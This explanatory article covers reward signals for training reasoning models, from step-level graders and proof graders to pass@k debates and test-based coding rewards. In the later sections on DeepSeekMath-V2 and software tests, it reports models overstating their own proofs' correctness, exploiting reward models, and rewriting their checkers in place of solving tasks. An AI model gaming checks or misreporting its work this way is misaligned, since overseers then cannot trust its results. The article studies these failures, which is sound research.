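First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, is also hard to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that judging these proofs, unlike short answers, is difficult without expert review. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on a new round.

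### Rewarding each step

Training on final answers cannot fix reasoning errors that still lead to the right answer, so some developers also score each step. A process reward model is a neural network that reads a problem and part of a solution and estimates whether the latest step is right.

The most direct way to train a network to judge steps of reasoning is to have people label the steps. For PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, people marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. OpenAI then used the trained network to choose the best of 1,860 solutions for each problem in a sample from the MATH benchmark. The network chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a network trained only on final answers. OpenAI measured this gain by final answers, so it does not show how often the chosen reasoning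 was valid. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of about 20% in the labels.

A cheaper method labels steps without human annotators. A program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times, and labels the latest step by the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. In the problem with five points, every continuation from the false step "each new point doubles the number of regions" would give the correct answer, 16, so the step would get the highest possible label. Like a value function, the method estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution. This is useful for assigning credit, but it doesn't test whether the step is valid.

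The developer also has to combine the step scores into a reward. If the reward is their sum, a solution with twenty trivial steps scored at 0.9 gets 18 points, while a concise one with five steps scored at 0.95 gets 4.75. Using the lowest step score instead removes the incentive for padding, but a single step mistakenly scored too low can then give the whole solution a low reward.

A policy trained against a step-level model can learn to exploit that model's errors, as it can with any learned reward. In one run that Gupta and Joshi review, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% while its reward rose. In another study, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions, so a good part of what the policy had learned was phrasing. Step-level models that stay fixed during training also become less accurate as the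 policy changes.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its two graders

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training but returned to them in November 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to grade whole proofs and used its grades as the reward for a second model that writes proofs.

Researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from a contest website, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. The researchers then trained a grading model to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Apart from a format check, the grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's. It therefore got half the full reward for giving 0.5 to a proof that deserved 0.

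But a grader can give a bad proof the correct score of 0 and justify it with faults that don't exist. Checking only the score has the same weakness as checking only a final answer. The team had experts rate the grader's analyses and trained a second grader to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. Because the second grader produced these ratings, they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would have been.

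The prover had a similar problem with honesty. When the team asked it to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader easily found flaws. In later training, the reward covered both the proof and the prover's assessment of it. For a correctly formatted attempt it is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment as judged by the second grader. With m at its maximum of 1, the possible rewards include these:

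| Proof's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a prover solves 30% of its problems completely and fails on the rest. If it always claims success, it averages 0.30. If it correctly reports its failures, it averages 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.24 ≈ 0.47. Giving up on every problem and saying so would earn only 0.24, so the prover still scores higher by trying.

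A grader that can judge a weak prover may not be able to judge a stronger one. In another study Gupta and Joshi review, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model it was checking became stronger. Shao and colleagues dealt with this problem by retraining the grader on new proofs. The grader examined each proof many times, and the second grader reviewed every reported fault. If enough analyses with the lowest score survived this review, the proof got that score, and if no real fault turned up, it got 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were thrown out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with expert opinion.

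For the hardest contest problems, the finished model used the same ability when searching for a proof. It wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its assessments, and wrote a revision for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments.

Human experts graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 of 120, where the best human score was 90. The problems from all three contests were already public, which makes this a less strict test than competing alongside the students. But only months before, *Proof or Bluff?* had reported that the best models scored 30% on a similar contest. Its attempts at automatic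 grading had also gone badly, with one model grader inflating some totals about twentyfold.

Passing 64 assessments by copies of one model is weaker evidence than passing 64 independent assessments, because the copies tend to overlook the same things. If each assessment had an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular gap, the chance that all 64 would miss it would be 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the grader can't recognize that kind of gap at all, more assessments won't help. Different models also miss many of the same things. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

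In 2026, researchers also tested general-purpose models on *TCSAlgBench* by having a prover and a verifier exchange up to ten rounds of comments. These runs produced the scores of 18.1% and 4.5%, so discussion alone did not make up for what the models couldn't prove.

### The olympiad gold medals of 2025

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their models wrote proofs in ordinary language, whereas AlphaProof had needed Lean the year before. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed Google's score of 35 out of 42 and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that five students had perfect scores and that the organizers could not confirm how much computing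 power the models used or whether people had intervened.

The companies have disclosed little about the training. Google said it used new reinforcement learning techniques that draw on data from multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It also gave Gemini "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and put general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. "Access" could mean that Gemini trained on these solutions or that it could consult them during the contest. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. He said progress on long proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards.

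Everything else is inference. Wei's remark suggests that OpenAI could score proofs that no simple program could check, and a trained grader is an obvious candidate. DeepSeekMath-V2, which used a trained grader, solved the same number of problems four months later, so this method can be enough to reach that level, but that does not show that either company used it. Training on Lean proofs, human solutions or many final answers might also have improved informal proofs, and the companies may well have combined several of these methods.

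### 722 manuscripts and one sign error

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. The collection includes 73 papers in theoretical computer science, a field in which GPT-5.5 had recently proved fewer than a fifth of the problems in *TCSAlgBench*.

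According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 that depended on informal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) warns in its guide to the papers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The warning proved justified within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers relied on. None of the three had Lean code. In a problem with a numerical answer, a wrong sign will often change the result, and the checker will then reject it. The error in these papers did not change the statements of the theorems, so it could not be detected from the statements alone. Lean would have rejected the first step that did not follow.

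Three of about 400 papers, less than 1%, have been withdrawn, all because of the same mistake. In mid-November, Xena still mentioned only these three. That record is remarkable compared with the bluffing of early 2025, but it counts only the errors that people have found, and the papers are not easy to check. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, describe the write-ups as sometimes difficult to understand, with incomplete citations, and have invited students, professors and amateurs to help rewrite them.

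The papers with Lean code are not a random sample, so we can't assume the others are as reliable. OpenAI may have formalized the easier proofs first, and some of the code covers only part of a paper. OpenAI has promised to add more formalizations as it obtains them. Each one will also test the informal proof, and counting how many proofs need repairs would give a much better estimate of the error rate than counting withdrawals.

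## Whether the signal takes a model beyond what it already knew

AlphaZero began with random moves and surpassed human experts by playing against itself. A reasoning model begins as a base model that has learned from a large amount of human mathematics, often including solutions to problems like the ones it will train on. If its scores rise during training, the reward may have produced new abilities or only made the model more reliable at using those it already had.

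### Why training does not start from random text

When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them has won, so even the first game gives the program a success and a failure to learn from. A language model that wrote random text would hardly ever earn a reward on a math problem. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a correct boxed answer takes five particular tokens in a row, the chance of producing them at any given point in the text is 1 in 10²⁵. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made only 5.3 million attempts during training, so with random text every reward would almost certainly have been zero.

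A base model's knowledge makes successes common enough to reward. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, suspect that it also limits the training, because attempts that depart from the base model's habits are mostly nonsense and receive no reward. Training therefore keeps reinforcing the kinds of solution the base model already writes. AlphaGo Zero's search could find good moves to which its network had assigned low probability, whereas GRPO learns only from what the model itself writes.

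### Measuring what a model can solve at all

To find out what a base model is capable of, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In this invented example with two problems, training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256:

| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
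|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The base model solves problem B in only 2% of attempts, but in 256 attempts it almost certainly succeeds at least once (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%). Training could make the model stop solving B if it strengthened an approach that works on problem A until the model no longer tried the one B requires.

In practice, researchers make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one of them:

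$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

### The case that the base model sets the limit

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other teams had trained on checked answers. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the trained versions were trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in six benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

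The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 similar ones and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

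Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model's abilities are limited to those of its base model, and that training only makes it find solutions more efficiently. Other training algorithms made little difference. In contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every k, so a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher.

The table supports a milder conclusion for the first 150 steps, when accuracy more than doubled and pass@256 barely changed, rising slightly on MATH-500. Most of the narrowing came later, while accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on similar ones. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so some of the narrowing may come from repeating a small set too often.

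To check whether the trained model's solutions were new, the researchers measured their perplexity under the base model, which is how improbable the text is for that model, averaged per token. The base model was about as likely to produce these solutions as its own more typical ones. But the test used only two problems, and an average can hide a few decisive steps. For example, if the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1% where the trained model gives them nearly 100%, those tokens raise the perplexity by less than 5% but make the base model about 10²⁰ times less likely to write the whole solution.

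### Lucky guesses at large k

With enough attempts, a model can get answers right by luck. A program that guessed blindly at AIME answers would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, but a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1024 of about 64%. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, it would solve about 19 on average. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. These counts alone can't show that either model reasoned its way to the answers.

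Yue and colleagues knew of this issue and read solutions by hand. They first removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without any working, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model correctly answered 7 and had a sound solution to at least 5, while the trained model correctly answered 6 and had a sound solution to 4. This shows that the base model could sometimes reason correctly about hard problems, but a difference of one problem is too small to show which model could solve more.

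Reading solutions is also harder than it sounds. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as examples of correct reasoning is wrong in two places. The problem concerns a town of 900 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and all 900 own candy hearts. Exactly 437 residents own two of these things and 234 own three. The model has to find X, the number who own all four, and after several false starts it uses a valid equation:

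$$900 = (195+367+562+900) - 437 - 2\times 234 - 3X$$

The model then gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it adds the numbers in brackets, and 805 instead of 905 when it adds 437 and 468. Both sums are 100 too small, so the errors cancel and it reaches the correct answer, 73.

### Counting only sound solutions

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the working that a model writes before its answer. The measure counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct working. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each one several times.

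Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that the DAPO team had trained on about 17,000 problems. Yue and colleagues had tested the same pair on AIME 2024 and found that the base model overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues found the same when they checked only final answers. When they also required sound working, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC problems, because the base model could solve most of them with sound working given enough attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

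This measure depends on the judge's accuracy. If 30 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer by luck and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, there is a 79% chance that it accepts at least one. Such errors probably help the base model more, because it guesses more often, so they would tend to hide the gap that Wen and colleagues found. Wrongly rejecting valid but untidy solutions could create a false gap. The researchers therefore inspected problems where the model had found the right answer but none of its solutions had passed, and agreed that the critical errors the judge had identified were real. For this pair of models, their result seems to me stronger evidence than a count of answers, though it does not show that training always extends what a model can do.

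Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, sound attempts receive a higher advantage on average, and GRPO makes them more common. The explanation fails on problems where a shortcut succeeds more often than a careful derivation.

In programming, Wen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions with a version trained further on checked answers. The further-trained version had a higher pass@k on most of six editions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other models. Guessing cannot explain this disagreement, because a program that passes a good set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Whether training widens or narrows what a model can solve seems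 to depend on the model, the problems and the training method.

### Longer training and easier first steps

According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that the early experiments often covered a single subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Liu and colleagues' own longer training produced new patterns of reasoning, but they also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. More training alone therefore does not reliably prevent the narrowing, and it made the narrowing worse in Yue and colleagues' run with 2,000 problems.

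The order of the problems may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do. Suppose a hard problem needs two techniques, and the base model uses each correctly in 1 of 1,000 attempts. If the two are independent, the model solves the problem once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts almost never produce a reward. Training first on easier problems that need only one technique can raise each success rate to 50%. The model then solves the hard problem in about a quarter of its attempts.

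Both techniques were already in the base model, so training could be described either as adding nothing or as letting the model solve a problem that was out of reach. Much of the dispute is about which description to use, because pass@k treats a success rate of one in a million almost exactly like a success rate of zero. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Their claim about a limit is therefore meaningful only for numbers of attempts that someone could actually make.

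A model's current score is also a poor guide to how far training can take it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained copies of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions saved at many stages of its training. Two copies both scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Early copies learned almost nothing even from correct rewards, while copies from later in pre-training did learn from them. This fits the view that reinforcement learning works only when the model has already learned something it can build on.

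### Training on random rewards

If a model improves when its rewards contain no information about the answers, the improvement must come from abilities it already had. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points when each attempt randomly earned 1 or 0 with equal probability. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

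Part of these gains may come from a low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Otherwise, a gain over a poorly prompted base model can look like better reasoning when the model has only learned how to present an answer.

Random rewards should not push a model in any particular direction, because on average every attempt has an advantage of zero. Researchers have offered three explanations for why the scores rose anyway.

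**Optimizer bias.** The first explanation is GRPO's clipping, which lets a common token gain more probability in one update than a rare one. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this amplifies behaviors learned in earlier training, whatever the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes program code as part of its reasoning, though it cannot run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of solutions with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under these rewards. Solutions with code were more often correct, so the model's score rose.

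Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculated an upper limit for the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes a model's output less varied, but in their experiments less variety did not by itself improve accuracy.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that MATH-500 problems may have contaminated Qwen2.5's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards then lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains largely disappear on AIME 2025, whose problems are too recent for Qwen2.5 to have memorized. But Chen and colleagues also found gains with Llama and QwQ models, and Mao and colleagues found them on newly generated problems, so contamination can't explain all of the gains.

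**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues instead point to how good the model already is. Coin-toss rewards go to about two wrong attempts when the model gets 12 of 16 right, and to about six when it gets only 4 right. Random rewards therefore do less damage to a stronger model, which is more likely to improve.

Mao and colleagues tested this by training two copies of OLMo-2 on the same written attempts with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of pre-training, and the other had also been through a little mid-training on more carefully chosen data. Both were rewarded for the same number of wrong attempts, but the later copy gained more.

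| Source of the attempts | Copy being trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in 16 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence than the run that reached 80%, because no single run could account for most of it. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for almost all of the average gain of 4.5 points across its 16 runs. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, even if training does not.

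In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem step by step. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training contained neither real problems nor information about answers, so the best run can only have strengthened something the model could already do.

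None of the three explanations accounts for every result, and they may all be partly right. Experiments meant to show what correct rewards teach should include a run with random rewards. In the Qwen experiment, correct rewards brought only 7.7 points more than random ones did. That gap may not hold for larger models or longer training, where random rewards might soon stop helping while correct ones continue to.

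### What proofs of open conjectures add

The problems in these experiments all had known answers. By late 2026, AI systems had solved problems that no human had, including many of those in OpenAI's October manuscripts. The best known problem solved by AI is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies precise limits on how irregularly the primes are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean.

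The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran a second, independently written kernel on the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. A lucky guess, which can inflate pass@k, could not have passed these checks.

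Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude cannot have copied one. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but in the process found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. These results refute any claim that such systems only reproduce known solutions.

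*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the objection that AI companies report only the famous problems that happen to suit their models. Yudkowsky argues that for decades people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody picked it after the fact for being easy.

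New proofs can still depend heavily on existing knowledge, whereas AlphaZero had no comparable body of earlier work to draw on. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. The solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem also had human predecessors. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a program by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution in November.

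Yudkowsky also expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That would follow if training on checkable rewards was the main cause of the success, which is plausible but not established. Anthropic has not published how it trained the model. Reinforcement learning, pre-training on more mathematics, or much more computation during the search could have been decisive. Alpöge's guidance also mattered. The proof developed from an analogy he suggested with an easier problem, though Claude went well beyond what he knew in the later stages.

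Claude's base model would probably not have written this proof in 1,024 attempts. But the trained model didn't write it in a single attempt either, so we can't tell from the proof how much reinforcement learning contributed. To measure that, someone would have to test the same model before and after this training, with the same tools, human help and computing budget. Mao and colleagues could compare OLMo at different stages of training because its developers had published those versions, but those models are far too weak to prove open conjectures.

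## What makes a task outside mathematics checkable

Yudkowsky expects AI to become very good at anything people can definitely test. If he is right, AI's abilities will depend heavily on which tasks people can test. Most work has no check as exact as Lean or Go's scoring rule. Several writers have tried to say what a task needs before a model can learn it by trial and error.

### Conditions for a useful check

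In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions instead of only marking them right or wrong. Wei argues that the better a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

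One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can test whether a proposed arrangement fits, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer, so the problem meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking, has worked on problems of this kind.

In *Verifiability*, an essay from November 2025, Karpathy asks whether an AI can practise a task. The task has to be resettable (the AI can start again after each attempt), efficient (the AI can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score the attempts). In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in identical simulators that always respond in the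 same way.

Here is roughly how five tasks meet these conditions:

| Condition | Game of Go | Contest problem with stored answer | Software patch with tests | Online order | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth (Wei) | yes | yes | mostly | yes | partly |
| Fast check (Wei) | yes | yes | usually | yes | no |
| Many checks at once (Wei) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Low noise (Wei) | yes | mostly | depends on the tests | yes | no |
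| Graded quality (Wei) | only if the margin counts | no | partly | no | yes |
| Resettable (Karpathy) | yes | yes | yes | only in a copy of the shop | no |
| Efficient (Karpathy) | yes | yes | yes | only in a copy of the shop | no |
| Rewardable (Karpathy) | yes | yes | yes | yes | after years |
| Identical repetitions (Patel) | yes | yes | yes | only in a copy of the shop | no |

Graded scores seem helpful but not essential, since AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both learned from binary results. Wei notes that averaging many such results gives a graded score.

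A program can easily confirm that a model ordered the right item online, so the task meets nearly all of Wei's conditions. But a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because the company would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why AI had made slower progress at operating computers than at writing code. He also mentions other reasons, such as a shortage of good visual training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lack of repeated practice matters. Developers can build copies of shops and office software for models to practise on. In June 2026 this still took a lot of human work, but Patel expects better coding models to take it over.

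Karpathy counts the ability to practise as part of verifiability, so his conditions already exclude the real shop. Patel explains why the repetitions should be identical. If only the model's actions change, a trainer can find out which actions made the difference.

Wei supports his claim by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also says, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore can't show how AI does on tasks that fail his conditions.

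### Whether checking is easier than solving

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives differential equations as another example. It can be hard to find a function y whose rate of change is 2xy, but if someone suggests y = e^(x²), a student can calculate its rate of change, 2x·e^(x²), and see that it fits. Internet security depends on a similar difference, because a computer can check the solution to an encryption problem in a split second but has practically no chance of finding it.

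Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, which would make checking their solutions easier than finding them. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is usually easy.

Wei gives examples of tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

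*Rethinking Verifiability* points out that checking a proposed answer to a contest problem without the stored answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. For example, someone told that 73 residents own all four items in the puzzle about rings and golf clubs has to work out the answer to know whether 73 is right.

The halting problem is a more extreme example of how producing something with a given property can be much easier than checking whether an arbitrary object has it. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single instruction to print 1 will do. But no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

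The usual reply is that this comparison is unfair because the author can choose any program, while the checker has to deal with all of them. If the checker may reject whatever it can't understand, the author can submit an easy program or add a proof that a complicated one halts. The same applies to products of two primes. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy. With very large numbers, someone who sees only the product may be unable to find the factors, but can check them quickly if the author supplies them.

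This reply works if the author wants to make checking easy, but an author who wants to deceive the checker will look for something that the checker misjudges. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewers to catch every mistake. Training makes whatever the checker accepts more common, so it can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

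It therefore matters how a checker treats an answer it can neither confirm nor refute. Lean rejects every proof it can't confirm, which loses some good ideas but lets no invalid argument through. A checker that accepts everything it can't refute is much easier to exploit.

Outside mathematics, a checker can often only refute a claim. A security hole in a program can be hard to find, but once someone reports one, others can usually confirm it by carrying out the attack. This makes AI systems useful for finding holes. But confirming and repairing many holes doesn't show that the program has no others.

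### Software tests

A program can pass its tests and still be incorrect, because tests examine a finite sample of its behaviour. Suppose a programmer tests a leap-year function on 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 tasks, uses tests to check repairs to real software. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, which is a change to the program's code. The patch passes if the task's tests succeed.

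*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the official fix. For each of 49 tasks, an attacking model saw the tests and part of the official fix, and tried to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed but behaved differently for 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, did so for 57.8%. Both models faced the same tests, so these rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests.

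A patch that behaves differently from the official fix is not always wrong, because a problem description may leave some cases open. In just 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches differed from the official fix on a case that the description mentions. Some patches were clearly wrong, such as one that applied a setting only to the file names used in the tests. If a problem is small, the shortest way to pass the tests is often to solve it. When Rajan withheld the official fix, 31% of the attacker's successful "exploits" turned out to be that fix.

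Since Rajan instructed these models to cheat, the results don't show how often ordinary training data contains wrong patches. To find out, Rajan examined 873 patches from the data behind an existing coding agent. All had passed their tests, and none matched the official fix word for word. Two AI reviewers agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one of them. No person checked their verdicts.

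In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate when they strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches that behave in ways the test author did not expect. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of these tests rejected the official fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

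Weak tests do not always harm training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed the score on new problems by only 0.2. The harm can be much greater if the model can change the tests, and some models learned to do this instead of solving the problems. One model altered its checker in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Other models never learned to change the tests, and in a separate experiment only two of eight did so without first training on examples of cheating.

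Developers have to look for such weaknesses during training as well as before it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers made 305 corrections to 114 collections of tasks. In one public collection, the model could look up the official fix in the project's version history. Another included problems with no description. The developers also corrected these faults for safety reasons, citing a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

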